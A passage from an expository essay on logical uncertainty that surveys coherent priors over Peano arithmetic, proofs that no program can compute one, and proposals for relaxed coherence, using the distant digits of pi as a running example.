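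Hahn's list has 10^100 sentences, φ(1), φ(2) and so on, of which exactly 90% are true. The process uses a fair coin toss to decide whether each of about the first 2 × 10^99 sentences it reaches is true. By then about 10^99 are false, which is the most there can be, so all the rest must be true. Sentences about numbers with short descriptions come up early, so they keep a probability near 0.5. These include small numbers and also any huge number that a short formula defines, even if the formula has nothing to do with φ.

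Hahn's figure of 0.5 does not account for short rules that would explain the 90%, such as "φ(n) is true unless n is divisible by 10". A theory containing this rule implies the statistic, so conditioning on the statistic makes both the theory and φ(3) more probable. The fault is clearest when the pattern of true and false sentences looks random and no short rule fits it.

Garrabrant's score produces a milder form of the same bias. Suppose again that exactly one of three sentences is true, but the first is shorter and has twice the weight of each of the others. Optimizing the worst-case score then gives the first a probability of about 0.40 and the others 0.30 each, although they differ only in length.

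It is easy to find a coherent prior that handles the list of ten correctly, for example by making all ten ways of having one false sentence equally likely. The difficulty is to get this behaviour across a whole language while still preferring short theories. Hahn records three ideas:

- Christiano suggested choosing the coherent assignment that maximises a weighted quantity similar to entropy.
- The idea Hahn thought most promising was to change what the mathematician learns, from "90% of the sentences are true" to "a sentence drawn at random, with short ones likelier, is true with probability 90%". The language would need new symbols for the weights to express this.
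- The process might also draw sentences in groups, or favour sentences that sum up many others.

Hahn considered none of these a complete proposal, but the example does not rule out a prior that has all four properties except speed.

### Faults that no prior could repair

Other faults come from coherence itself. The philosopher Hilary Putnam demanded that any theory of inductive reasoning have a language rich enough for science and probabilities that are accessible, ideally computable. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) examine these demands in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* and prove that no program can compute a coherent distribution over the completions of PA, even if it only has to give each probability to a requested accuracy.

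Suppose there were such a program, and picture the distribution as a tree that forks at each sentence. Every fork with positive probability has at least one branch with positive probability, and an algorithm can find one by computing both branches' probabilities more and more accurately until one is clearly above 0. Repeating this at each fork would list a complete theory that contains PA. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules this out, because any consistent theory containing PA that an algorithm can list leaves some sentence undecided. So no coherent prior over PA can do better than an approximation scheme like Demski's.

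Mercier and colleagues also give a simple prior that a program can approximate. The construction starts with PA and goes through all sentences in order, adding each one unless the sentences already included refute it, and adding its negation if they do. This produces a single completion, in which every sentence has probability 0 or 1 and conditioning changes nothing. They then build several completions from different starting assumptions and average them. Unlike Demski's prior, such an average still gives probability 0 to some sentences that are consistent with PA.

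Demski points out a weakness in his own prior, which is that the probability of a general law need not approach 1 as a reasoner sees more instances of it. Suppose the process starts from PA and the law is "PA is consistent." The law's negation is consistent with PA, so the process has a positive chance of drawing the negation first. Checking more numbers does not reduce that chance, because each check only confirms something PA already proves.

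Gaifman's condition would remove the weakness, but any distribution that satisfies it gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define the set of true sentences, and Mercier and colleagues use his theorem to show that no formula can define such a distribution either. No approximation scheme can therefore converge to one, because the scheme's limit would be definable.

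Demski therefore looked at a weaker demand, which applies only to the simplest general laws. Logicians classify sentences of arithmetic by their quantifiers:

- A *Π1 sentence* has the form "for every x, R(x)", where a program can check R(x) for any particular number x. "Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" is one, and so is "PA is consistent". A single counterexample is enough to refute it.
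- A *Π2 sentence* has the form "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)". An example is "beyond every number there are two primes that differ by 2". If some x had no such y, a search for one would simply never end, so a finite search cannot reveal a counterexample.

PA proves every instance of a true Π1 sentence, so a reasoner who accepts PA has in effect seen all the instances. If confidence should approach 1 as instances accumulate, every true Π1 sentence should have probability 1. The reasoner would then be certain that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove.

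At a MIRI workshop in July 2013, the mathematician Will Sawin found that the weaker demand also has a serious drawback. If a coherent distribution is the limit of an approximation scheme and gives probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence, it gives probability 0 to some true Π2 sentence. MIRI released Sawin and Demski's report on the result in December 2014. Its abstract says that some short true Π2 sentences get arbitrarily low probabilities, and a short argument shows that one of them gets probability exactly 0.

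1. Every false Π2 sentence has probability 0. If "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)" is false, there is a number n for which no y works. "For every y, not R(n, y)" is then a true Π1 sentence, so it has probability 1. It contradicts the Π2 sentence, whose probability must be 0.
2. Let P_t(φ) be the probability that the approximation scheme gives φ at time t. With Gödel's technique for self-reference, one can write a sentence φ that is equivalent to "for every k there is a time t later than k at which P_t(φ) is below 1/k". This is a Π2 sentence. Since the scheme converges, φ is true exactly when its limiting probability, P(φ), is 0.
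3. If φ were false, step 1 would give P(φ) = 0, and φ would be true after all. So φ is true, and its probability is 0.

This φ is artificial, and the theorem does not show that the distribution gives probability 0 to any sentence a mathematician would care about, such as the claim about pairs of primes. But infinitely many true Π2 sentences must have probability 0. If there were only finitely many, one could define the true Π2 sentences as those that have positive probability or are on a finite list of exceptions. That definition would have the form "there is an x such that for every y …", but a classical theorem of logic shows that truth for Π2 sentences has no definition of this form. The errors are permanent, because conditioning never raises a probability of 0.

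Demski's prior, when started from PA, avoids these errors by giving probability below 1 to some true Π1 sentences, such as "PA is consistent". A different prior could give any particular one of these sentences a higher probability. But any coherent prior that a program can approximate must either give some true Π1 sentence probability below 1 or give infinitely many true Π2 sentences probability 0.

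## Why can a distribution over complete theories express no doubt about a computation?

Sentences such as "PA is consistent" cause trouble for a prior over complete theories because PA leaves them open. PA does settle the output of the pi program, and here every coherent distribution has a simpler fault, which is that it leaves no room for doubt. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Uniform Coherence*, an early version of *Inductive Coherence*, gave this as their reason for looking beyond coherent distributions. Applied to the 10^100th digit of pi, their argument has three steps:

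1. PA proves the output of every program that halts, so it proves which digit the pi program outputs and refutes the other nine.
2. A coherent distribution gives probability 1 to every sentence that PA proves and 0 to every sentence that PA refutes.
3. A coherent distribution therefore gives the true digit probability 1 and each of the other nine digits probability 0.

The length of a theorem's proof doesn't affect its probability. A computer can prove from PA's axioms almost at once that the fifth digit of pi after the decimal point is 9. Nobody could write out the step-by-step proof of the 10^100th digit's value, but that value is also a theorem, so both facts have probability 1.

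Every completion of PA contains all of PA's theorems, including the one that states the digit, so the correct digit gets probability 1 however the completions are weighted. Conditioning on evidence does not change this, because it only removes some completions, and the rest still agree. A distribution could give a false digit a probability of 10% only by putting weight on a theory that contains both PA and the sentence stating that digit. That theory is inconsistent, even if the shortest proof of a contradiction is too long for anyone to find.

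Demski takes from Gaifman the example of Marin Mersenne, a seventeenth-century mathematician who believed that 2^67 − 1 is prime. No one proved him wrong for more than two centuries. A coherent distribution over the completions of PA gives Mersenne's belief probability 0, which is correct but is no guide to what a person in the seventeenth century should have thought. Someone who knew only the number's size and used the rule that a number N is prime with probability 1/ln N would have given the belief a probability of about 1 in 46.

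### Two limits of the argument

A finite list of axioms about addition, multiplication and order is enough to prove the result of any calculation that ends, so replacing PA with a weaker theory that includes these axioms still leaves no doubt about the result. Let A be the sentence that joins these axioms with "and". For any program that halts, pure logic proves either "if A, the program outputs 7" or "if A, the program does not output 7".

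A coherent distribution over the completions of pure logic can still give "the program outputs 7" a probability of 0.1, but only by giving weight to theories in which A is false, where the symbols for addition and multiplication do not have their usual meaning. Conditional on A, the probability is 0 or 1 again. This is the wrong kind of doubt, because someone who is unsure of a distant digit of pi does not doubt that 1 + 1 = 2.

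The argument holds for claims that someone could settle by running a program until it halts, such as the claim about the digit of pi. Garrabrant and colleagues write that a coherent distribution over PA must give probability 1 to all true statements about the behaviour of computations, which is too broad. A counterexample is a program that searches for a contradiction in PA and halts if it finds one. If PA is consistent, the program never halts, but PA cannot prove this, so a coherent distribution can give "this program never halts" a probability of 0.6.

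### Why no program can compute a coherent distribution

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel follow a branch of the tree of sentences to prove that no program can compute a coherent distribution over PA. A proof by rounding is shorter and uses only claims about what programs output.

Suppose a program could compute the probability of any sentence to within 0.1. A second program, Sorter, could then answer "yes" if the computed value is above 0.5 and "no" otherwise. A theorem of PA has probability 1, so its computed value is at least 0.9 and Sorter answers "yes". A sentence that PA refutes has a computed value of at most 0.1, so Sorter answers "no". Sentences that PA leaves open could get either answer. Sorter would always halt, and it would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones.

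No program can do this. If Sorter existed, a programmer could write a second program, Contrary, that contains a copy of Sorter. By a standard technique, Contrary can also refer to its own text. It runs Sorter on the sentence "Contrary outputs 0" and then does the opposite of what the answer suggests:

- If Sorter answers "yes", Contrary outputs 1. PA then refutes the sentence, so the answer should have been "no".
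- If Sorter answers "no", Contrary outputs 0. PA then proves the sentence, so the answer should have been "yes".

Sorter is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist, and neither can a program that computes a coherent distribution. Logicians express this by calling the provable and the refutable sentences computably inseparable.

The same argument applies to any program that assigns a probability to every sentence, even if the probabilities are not coherent. For each such program, there is a version of Contrary that always halts and about whose output the program either assigns more than 50% to a false sentence or at most 50% to a true one. A reasoner that is itself a program will therefore be uncertain or wrong about some computations that halt. *Embedded Agency* describes the resulting choice between a distribution that no program can compute and one that conflicts with logic somewhere.

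### Probabilities that only have to be right in the end

An approximation scheme such as Demski's asks for less. Garrabrant and colleagues define such a scheme as a program M that takes a number n and a sentence φ and outputs a fraction M_n(φ) between 0 and 1. A larger n gives the program more time. The scheme approximates a distribution P if, for every sentence φ,

lim M_n(φ) = P(φ) as n grows.

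If P is coherent, the scheme is *coherent in the limit*. Demski's algorithm has this property.

This seems to make room for doubt, since only the limit has to be coherent. M_n can give "the program outputs 7" a probability of 0.1 for as long as the program is still running. The trouble is that M_n can also give it any other probability. Suppose the digit is in fact a 3 and the pi program finishes at stage N. Here are three schemes that differ only in their probabilities for the ten possible outputs before stage N:

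| Scheme | "It outputs 7" | "It outputs 3" | Sum for all ten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Overconfident | 0.999 | about 0.0001 | 1 |
| Contradictory | 0.999 | 0.999 | 9.99 |

From stage N on, all three schemes give 3 a probability of 1 and the other digits 0. Changing finitely many terms of a sequence doesn't change its limit, so if one of these schemes is coherent in the limit, all three are. But suppose someone uses the contradictory scheme before stage N to price ten tickets, one for each digit, that each pay $10 if their digit is correct. That person would pay $99.90 for a set that is certain to return exactly $10.

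A scheme can make the same mistake about every digit of pi it has not yet reached, giving a probability of 0.999 to the claim that the digit is a 7. It corrects each probability after a finite time, but at every stage infinitely many remain uncorrected.

Garrabrant and colleagues make the same point in *Logical Induction* with a program that might output 0 or 1. A scheme can assign 100% probability to both outputs until someone runs the program, although a reasoner could notice much earlier that the program can't output both. *Uniform Coherence* concludes that such estimates defeat the purpose of assigning probabilities, which was to have a usable estimate without running the computation.

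### Why a faster or stricter scheme does not help

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, reject the idea that a good scheme is simply one that approaches its limit as quickly as possible. If a mathematical question belongs to a class in which 25% of the answers have been "yes", a quick estimate of the probability of "yes" should be close to 0.25. But the limit for each question is 0 or 1, and a scheme can approach it quickly without ever giving an estimate near 0.25. Judged by distance from the limit, a scheme that assigned 99.9% probability to the distant digit being 3, and happened to be right, would be better than one that gave each possible digit 10%.

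Another approach requires M_n to give probability 1 to every theorem with a proof of length n or less. *Uniform Coherence* attributes this approach to Demski and finds that it has the same problem. Unless the true digit has a proof much shorter than the record of the pi program's run, the requirement has no effect on the digit's probabilities until n exceeds 10^100, and by then there has been time to run the program.

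It would also help to know how far an estimate is from its limit. An external reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) strongly suspected that no algorithm can determine this distance. The rounding argument shows that the reviewer was right, at least for margins below one half. Suppose an algorithm could always decide whether M_n(φ) was within 0.1 of its limit. We could increase n until it returned "yes", which it eventually would because the scheme converges. M_n(φ) would then be within 0.1 of P(φ), and rounding it would give us Sorter.

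A scheme whose estimates never decreased would at least provide a lower bound, such as "the probability is at least 0.3". No coherent distribution over PA allows this for all sentences. P(φ) and P(not φ) add up to 1, so a lower bound on P(not φ) gives an upper bound on P(φ). As the estimates for both sentences rose, the upper and lower bounds would converge on P(φ), and a program could compute it to any accuracy.

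Mercier and colleagues conclude that a distribution a program can reach only in the limit is useless to finite reasoners. They acknowledge that statisticians also rely on long-run results, but answer that statisticians trust such results when the rate of convergence is reasonable, and that nothing guarantees the rate here. They seem right about what the limit guarantees, but a particular scheme could still give sensible estimates after finitely many steps.

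### How far does Demski's defence go?

Demski made a similar claim for his own algorithm. Before it finds a sentence's proof, the algorithm evaluates the sentence by how well it fits the evidence, so it does not have to behave like the overconfident scheme in the table.

The algorithm even gives the right answer in a simplified version of the digit example. Suppose that only the ten sentences "it outputs 0" to "it outputs 9" matter, and that the algorithm soon finds that the program has exactly one output. If the ten sentences are equally likely to be drawn, each comes first in a tenth of the rounds and excludes the others, so each gets a probability of 10%.

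This result depends on the length of the sentences, not on how often 7 has appeared among the known digits. PA's basic notation writes 7 as "next" applied seven times to 0. If each "next" halves the chance of drawing the sentence, 0 gets a probability of about 50% and 7 gets about 0.4%. Evidence about frequencies may not correct this. Christiano objected in 2013 that Demski's prior does not reliably apply a known frequency to individual cases.

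The way evidence changes the estimates is also a problem. Suppose a reasoner assigns probability 1/2 to a statement A and conditions on each implication it proves. Another statement, B, has probability 1/2, independently of A. A proof of "A implies B" excludes the case where A is true and B is false. This removes half of A's weight and leaves the weight of "not A" unchanged, so A's probability falls to 1/3. A second implication of the same kind reduces it to 1/5, and ten reduce it to 1/1025. Proofs that other statements imply A raise its probability again in the same way.

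According to *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, someone who chooses which implications to prove can push the probability of a statement as far down or up as they like, even if every proof is correct. *Embedded Agency* says that beliefs updated this way can swing wildly without settling on reasonable estimates. Demski's algorithm draws new theories in each round and converges, so its estimates can't keep swinging forever, but convergence doesn't limit how far they swing beforehand.

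Demski's defence is therefore a reason to study his algorithm further, but it does not show that coherence in the limit is an adequate standard, because the contradictory scheme meets that standard too. *Uniform Coherence* modifies his algorithm and adds a stronger criterion for its estimates at finite stages.

### Does probability theory itself force the certainty?

In April 2016 MIRI announced this work in a post by Soares, its executive director. The post said that the axioms of probability theory force a probability of 0 or 1 on any statement that one could deduce in principle. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was considering support for MIRI, had asked reviewers to assess three of its papers. One of its own advisers objected to the sentence in the post. In the adviser's view, the requirement comes from coherent distributions, which are only one kind of distribution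 over statements. The adviser added that the paper seemed to cite other work without this requirement. (*Uniform Coherence* does cite research on measuring and handling inconsistency in collections of beliefs.)

An external reviewer of the same paper described the problem much as MIRI had. The reviewer wrote that traditional Bayesian analysis gives "the 10^100th digit is a 7" a probability of zero or one, because only computation is needed to determine the digit. The reviewer wanted a theory that gives that statement a probability of roughly 1/10 and still makes the probabilities of the ten digits add up to 1.

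Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, accepted the adviser's point that a probability distribution can have uncorrelated variables named "φ" and "not φ", because the names are only labels. For example, each of the four combinations of true and false could have probability 1/4. This satisfies every axiom of probability theory, although it gives a 1/4 chance that φ and "not φ" are both true. Soares replied that such a distribution doesn't help in reasoning about logic. Coherence implies logical omniscience, so it must be weakened, and the question is which weakening gives useful predictions about computations.

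The adviser was right about the wording, and the same correction applies to the argument that a settled fact must be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2. In probability theory, B is at least as probable as A if B holds in every case where A holds. The person who builds the distribution chooses which cases to include. The settled fact becomes certain only if they exclude every case that PA can refute, however long the refutation.

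A distribution for the pi program could have ten cases, one for each digit, with a probability of 0.1 each. It is an ordinary probability distribution, and the program has only one output in each case. But it gives a total probability of 0.9 to nine cases that PA refutes. Soares's reply leaves open which of PA's theorems a reasoner must respect before finding their proofs.

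## Could the consistency requirement be relaxed instead?

The ten-case distribution for the pi program uses only one of the facts that PA proves about the program, that it prints exactly one digit. A general theory of this kind must specify which logical facts a reasoner has to respect. Statisticians and philosophers worked on this problem long before MIRI did. Their proposals still assign probabilities to sentences but require less than full coherence.

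I. J. Good, who recognised the problem in 1950, let probabilities change as a person thinks, even without new observations, and later called such probabilities "evolving". Someone who has not run the pi program can then give each digit 10% and move to certainty when the run ends. Coherence becomes a goal to work towards. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), examined a model of this kind and found that it provides very little guidance on what a person should believe today, because the theorems of probability theory would apply only at the end of inquiry, once the person's beliefs had become fully coherent. Approximation schemes that are coherent in the limit have the same weakness.

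The model also gives little guidance on how to change one's mind. Suppose a scientist gives a hypothesis h a probability of 0.5 and "h and e" a probability of 0.3, and then proves that h implies e. The two probabilities now have to be equal. The scientist can lower the first to 0.3, raise the second to 0.5, or raise both to 0.6. Garber points out that all three changes restore coherence, so the proof could lower the probability of h, leave it unchanged or raise it.

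### Counting only what a person can derive

In the standard test, a person is incoherent if they would accept a set of bets that loses money in every possible case. Hacking's 1967 reply to Savage, *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, changes what "possible" means. A case is possible for a person unless they know it is false, and someone can know the premises of an argument without knowing its conclusion. For a person who has read the pi program but not run it, all ten digits are possible, so 10% for each passes the test. If they then derive that the digit is even, the five odd digits stop being possible.

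The amount of doubt now depends on what the person has worked out. Garber objects that tying coherence to a person's logical knowledge leaves little mathematical structure and makes the theory depend on the disputed notion of knowledge. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, ask what difference remains between coherent and incoherent beliefs if the person decides which cases count. Someone who has not noticed that a program can't print both 3 and 7 could give each a probability of 0.999 and still count as coherent.

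Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show that no single assignment of probabilities can meet a relaxed requirement to respect all the obvious inferences and none of the others. An assignment respects the step from A to B if it gives B at least as much probability as A. If it respects the steps from A to B and from B to C, then P(A) ≤ P(B) ≤ P(C), so it also respects the step from A to C. A long chain of obvious steps can lead from A to a conclusion that does not obviously follow from A, so an assignment that respects every obvious inference must also respect some that are not obvious.

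The record of the pi program's run is a chain of this kind, and anyone who knows the programming language can check any single step. The first sentence gives the machine's starting state and is certain. If the probability never falls from one sentence to the next, the last sentence, which contains the digit, is also certain.

The true digit can have a probability of 10% only if the probability falls by a total of 0.9 along the chain. With more than 10^100 steps, the average drop per step would be less than 10^-100, too small for anyone to notice. But this doesn't realistically describe the person's doubt, because nobody has an opinion about most of the sentences in the chain, or has even written them down.

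### Implications as facts to learn

Garber wanted to explain how evidence that scientists already have can support a new theory. In 1915, Einstein argued for new gravitational field equations by showing that they explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. The anomaly already had a probability of about 1, so conditioning on it could not make the equations much more likely. Einstein discovered that the equations implied the anomaly, which a logically omniscient reasoner would have known already.

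Garber's solution is to treat probability theory as a hand-held calculator for one problem at a time, not as a robot that knows the whole language of science. The user enters only the sentences that matter to the problem. One of them can be "h implies e", which the calculator treats as having no internal structure. Coherence then requires certainty only about *tautologies*, which are combinations of the entered sentences that are true whichever of those sentences are true.

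Garber adds one rule so that "implies" keeps some of its meaning. The case in which h is true, h implies e, and e is nevertheless false must have probability 0. He proved that a reasoner can obey this rule and still be uncertain about every implication, except that a tautology never implies a contradiction. In his numerical example, e is already certain and the other probabilities are as follows:

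| | h implies e | h does not imply e |
|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

At first, h has probability 0.4. When the scientist discovers that h implies e, only the first column remains, and the probability of h rises to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

The rule also allows the opposite result. If we change the first row to 0.1 and 0.3 and the second to 0.3 and 0.3, h still starts at 0.4 and e is still certain, but the same discovery now lowers h to 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. A scientist with these beliefs would lose confidence in a theory on learning that it explains the known facts. Unlike the evolving model, conditioning determines exactly how the scientist should respond to a proof once the starting probabilities are set, but the scientist is still free to choose those probabilities.

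Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017) that Garber's solution and its successors have serious internal difficulties and cannot solve the problem of old evidence. Even if he is right, Garber's theorem shows that coherence over a limited list of sentences is compatible with doubt about logic.

For the pi program, the calculator could hold ten units, from "it outputs 0" to "it outputs 9". It would allow a probability of 10% for each, but it would also allow 99.9% for each unless the user added that exactly one of them is true. Requiring certainty about tautologies can also be excessive. With 300 units, there are 2^300 combinations of true and false, or about 2 × 10^90, and no one can go through them all to see whether a complicated sentence is a tautology. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that people's actual doubts don't follow any such rule.

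### Consistency within a small set of sentences

Gaifman returned to the subject in a 2004 article, *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*. It requires coherence only within a finite set of sentences and with respect to the logical relations that a reasoner with limited resources recognises. Two equivalent sentences can have different probabilities as long as the reasoner has not recognised that they are equivalent.

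For the pi program, the set could contain the ten sentences about its output and every sentence built from them with "and", "or" and "not". If the reasoner also recognises that the program outputs exactly one digit, this leaves the same ten cases as before. Any ten weights that add up to 1 are coherent within the set. Equal weights give each digit 10% and "the digit is even" 50%. If the reasoner starts with equal weights and later proves that the digit is even, conditioning on that gives each of the five even digits 20%.

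If the set contained every line of a proof that traces the run, and the reasoner recognised each step, only one case would remain and the true digit would have probability 1. The chain of obvious steps that caused problems for the previous proposals causes none here, because most of the steps are outside the set.

Someone still has to choose the set of statements. A person who considers only "it outputs 7" and "it does not output 7", and gives them equal probabilities, gives 7 a probability of 50%. The same person gives it 10% when considering all ten digits equally. Each assignment is coherent within its own set, but a person who used both could pay $5 for a ticket worth $10 if the digit is 7 and then sell it for $1. The set does not determine the probabilities, either. A probability of 99.1% for 7 and 0.1% for each of the other nine digits adds up to 100%, just as 10% for each digit does.

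Elga and Rayo accept that one person can have several probability assignments, each for a different kind of choice. In their example, two people are trying to fill blank squares with an English word that ends in MT. Both know the word "dreamt" and would say yes if asked whether it ends in MT, but only one of them thinks of it when looking at the squares. On their view, the information is available to the other person for some purposes but not for filling the squares, and people should act on the assignment for the kind of choice they face.

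This theory also covers the time and effort that thinking takes, which Savage had asked about. In another of Elga and Rayo's examples, John Watson must solve a hard logic problem within seconds to stop a bomb from going off, and the answer is on a note within reach. Standard theory treats Watson as already certain of the answer, so even glancing at the note would be wasted effort. Elga and Rayo apply the ordinary rule of maximising expected utility to the choice of what to attend to next. They also require obvious logical information to become available as a person's attention shifts, and say that rational people often have to think in ways that bring their separate assignments together. The person with two prices for the ticket should compare them, but the comparison alone does not settle whether to keep 50% or 10%.

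### Measuring incoherence

Another response is to admit that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent and measure how incoherent it is, as Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane did in a 2012 article, *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* They start from a game in which a bookmaker sets prices and a gambler chooses which bets to make at those prices. The prices are incoherent if the gambler can be sure of winning. One measure of incoherence is the bookmaker's guaranteed loss divided by the sum of the most the bookmaker could lose on each bet.

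Someone who uses the contradictory scheme to price the ten pi tickets pays $99.90 and gets back $10, a 90% rate of loss. At $1.50 per ticket, the certain loss is $5 out of $15, or 33%, and at $1 per ticket it is 0. This is a clear reason to prefer 10% for each digit to 99.9% for each, but not to prefer it to 99.1% for 7 and 0.1% for each of the others, because those ten tickets also cost $10 in total.

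By the standard rules, however, even a single price of $1 is incoherent, because the digit is already settled. Here, Seidenfeld and colleagues instead measure incoherence as the distance between the price and the true value. If the digit is in fact 3, a probability of 10% for "it outputs 3" has an incoherence of 0.9, while a lucky guess of 99.9% has an incoherence of only 0.001. The lucky guess therefore scores better, and no one can calculate either score without knowing the digit.

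These measures are more useful for deciding what to do next when one's prices are already incoherent. Suppose a bookmaker sells tickets on the remainder when a very large number is divided by 3, and the correct ticket pays $1. The ticket for remainder 0 costs 20 cents, and those for remainders 1 and 2 cost 30 cents each. A gambler can buy all three for 80 cents and collect a dollar. The bookmaker now has to price a bet on remainder 2 against remainder 0, which is called off if the remainder is 1.

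The usual formula for conditional probability gives 0.3/(0.2 + 0.3), or 60 cents. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that a price set this way does not increase the rate of loss, so Bayesian calculation can make sense even for someone who is not coherent. By their theorem, no price from 50 cents to about 66 cents would increase the rate.

### Giving weight to impossible worlds

Philosophers often describe belief in terms of possible worlds. The pi program prints the same digit in all of them, so to give several digits a probability of 10% each, one can add *impossible worlds*, in which PA's axioms are true but the program prints something else. Elliott (2017), in *Impossible worlds and partial belief*, explains that supporters of this approach usually allow a world for every set of sentences that contains, for each sentence, the sentence, its negation, or both. If they allowed only worlds that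 obeyed some weaker logic, a believer would have to be omniscient about that logic instead.

For a single sentence S, there are three such worlds. In one only S is true, in another only "not S" is true, and in the third both are. If the worlds have weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, S and "not S" each have a probability of 0.9, a nonsensical result that the rules of coherence were supposed to exclude.

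Elliott raises a different objection. If a set of worlds has a probability, probability theory also gives one to the set of all the other worlds. In the example, the worlds where S is true have a total weight of 0.9, so the worlds where S is not true have a total weight of 0.1. The sentence "not S" doesn't pick out exactly this second set, because it is also true in the world where both S and "not S" are true. No other sentence does either, since every sentence is true along with S in some impossible worlds.

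The theory therefore gives people at least as many degrees of belief that no sentence can express as ones that some sentence can. Elliott argues that restricting the worlds enough to avoid this would bring back a strong form of logical infallibility. For someone designing a computer program, it may not matter that some stored numbers correspond to no sentence, but the lack of any constraint on the numbers matters much more.

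Some work in agent foundations deliberately uses a very weak constraint. *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* requires only that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to no more than 1. The post does not assume logical omniscience, because it is about how much computation a task needs and no computable reasoner is logically omniscient. The condition suits that purpose but can't guide betting, because a reasoner could give each of the ten digits a probability of 99.9% as long as it gave each negation no more than 0.1%.

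### Relaxed consistency as an algorithm

Christiano's 2014 MIRI report *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics* proposes a tractable algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical sentences and updates them on observations. He describes the main technical difficulty as making the consistency constraints loose enough for a reasoner with limited resources while still allowing it to make useful inferences and learn correctly from evidence.

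Loosening the constraints can leave a reasoner unable to use what it knows. Suppose it gives both A and "A implies B" a probability of 0.9. Each is false with probability 0.1, so both are true with probability at least 0.8, and B must also have a probability of at least 0.8. Without this constraint, the reasoner could give B a probability of 0.1, and what it knew about A would be useless for judging B. But keeping all such constraints and checking them case by case again requires about 2 × 10^90 cases for 300 basic sentences. Even coherence within a finite set, as Gaifman proposed, can therefore require too much computation.

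Soares and Fallenstein discuss this in their 2015 MIRI report *Questions of reasoning under logical uncertainty*. A reasoner with limited time has to consider what they call impossible possibilities, which logic rules out but the reasoner has not yet ruled out. Nine of the ten outputs of the pi program are examples. Soares and Fallenstein ask what these possibilities are in general and how a reasoner should weigh them. Their abstract says that no satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty yet existed. The philosophical proposals include several accounts of what the possibilities are, but hardly any of how to weigh them.

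### Where could the 10% come from?

Sometimes a random experiment supplies part of the answer. A standard test for prime numbers makes a random choice and does a short calculation. A composite number passes at most one time in four. Suppose a number near 10^100 starts with a probability of 1 in 230 of being prime and then passes ten independent tests. A composite number would pass all ten at most once in about a million attempts, so the probability of being prime rises to at least about 99.98%. The tests justify the size of the increase, but the starting figure of 1 in 230 has to come from somewhere else.

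Christiano suggests in his report that mathematical theories can act as a hidden structure behind physical observations, so that observations count as evidence about mathematics. Seidenfeld and colleagues describe such an experiment for pi, using an idea of Good's. In it, a statistician who doesn't know the sixth decimal digit of pi has an assistant, the "Stooge", who knows more than he reports.

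1. The Stooge draws random points in a circle with a square inscribed in it. A point falls inside the square with probability 2/π, or about 0.6366.
2. The Stooge reports only whether each point is a hit or a miss, and does not say what the target is. The statistician treats the hit rate as an unknown quantity, like the bias of a coin, and starts with every value equally likely.
3. In the example, 10^16 points give a hit rate of 0.63661977236. The statistician becomes more than 99.9% sure that the true rate is between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990.
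4. The Stooge converts these rates into values of pi. All of them have 2 as the sixth decimal digit.

Each further digit of pi takes about a hundred times as many points, so the experiment could never reach the 10^100th digit. But before the experiment begins, the statistician's beliefs about the hit rate are spread evenly over a wide range. These beliefs imply that all ten values of a very distant digit of pi are almost equally likely, so the Stooge would report a probability of about 10% that the digit is a 7.

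The figure is sensible, but it depends on how the Stooge disguises the question. If the Stooge had presented it as a coin with two sides, 7 and not 7, the statistician might have started at 50%. Seidenfeld and colleagues raise a similar objection by asking how the statistician could state exactly what she knows about pi, so that the Stooge can choose the right substitute. They prefer to do without the Stooge, accept that the starting beliefs are incoherent and use Bayes' rule anyway. They show that the beliefs then converge on 2/π and that their measure of incoherence goes to 0, but this is again a result about the limit.

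*Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) combines probability with the theory of algorithms to model fair bets on unproved mathematical statements. MacFie expects some subjectivity to remain in what the mathematician Doron Zeilberger calls semi-rigorous proofs, which would establish a statement only with high probability. If so, two careful people could disagree about the fair price of a bet without either making a mistake.

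Someone who gives 99.1% probability to a 7 at every place in pi they have not yet looked up will find, after checking a few hundred digits, that they were wrong about nine times in ten. Relaxed consistency does not count this against them, because it compares the probabilities of related sentences with one another, not with the answers to earlier questions.

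## How did sequences of computations become the test of good beliefs?

If someone is almost certain that each digit of pi they haven't looked up is a 7, their mistake shows only over a series of questions. In August 2015 Garrabrant proposed using such series to judge any program that assigns probabilities to sentences. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), quotes his proposal at length.

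Garrabrant wrote that earlier approaches all kept some form of logical omniscience. Some researchers assumed it outright and gave probabilities only to sentences that the axioms leave open. Others assumed it within a finite set of sentences or rules, and still others tried to make sense of inconsistent worlds in order to give them probabilities. He saw a good reason to keep it, since a reasoner that knows the consequences of its beliefs behaves predictably, which makes it easier to prove theorems about it.

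His alternative was to let a program run forever and prove that its probabilities eventually become good. This test is too weak on its own, because any program that searches through all possible proofs will eventually give every provable sentence probability 1 and every refutable one 0. The questions therefore have to get harder as the program gets more time. In Garrabrant's example, the program must repeatedly give the probability that some digit of pi is a 5. It can run for longer each time, but the digit is so much further out that it never has enough time to compute it, so its answers should approach 1/10.

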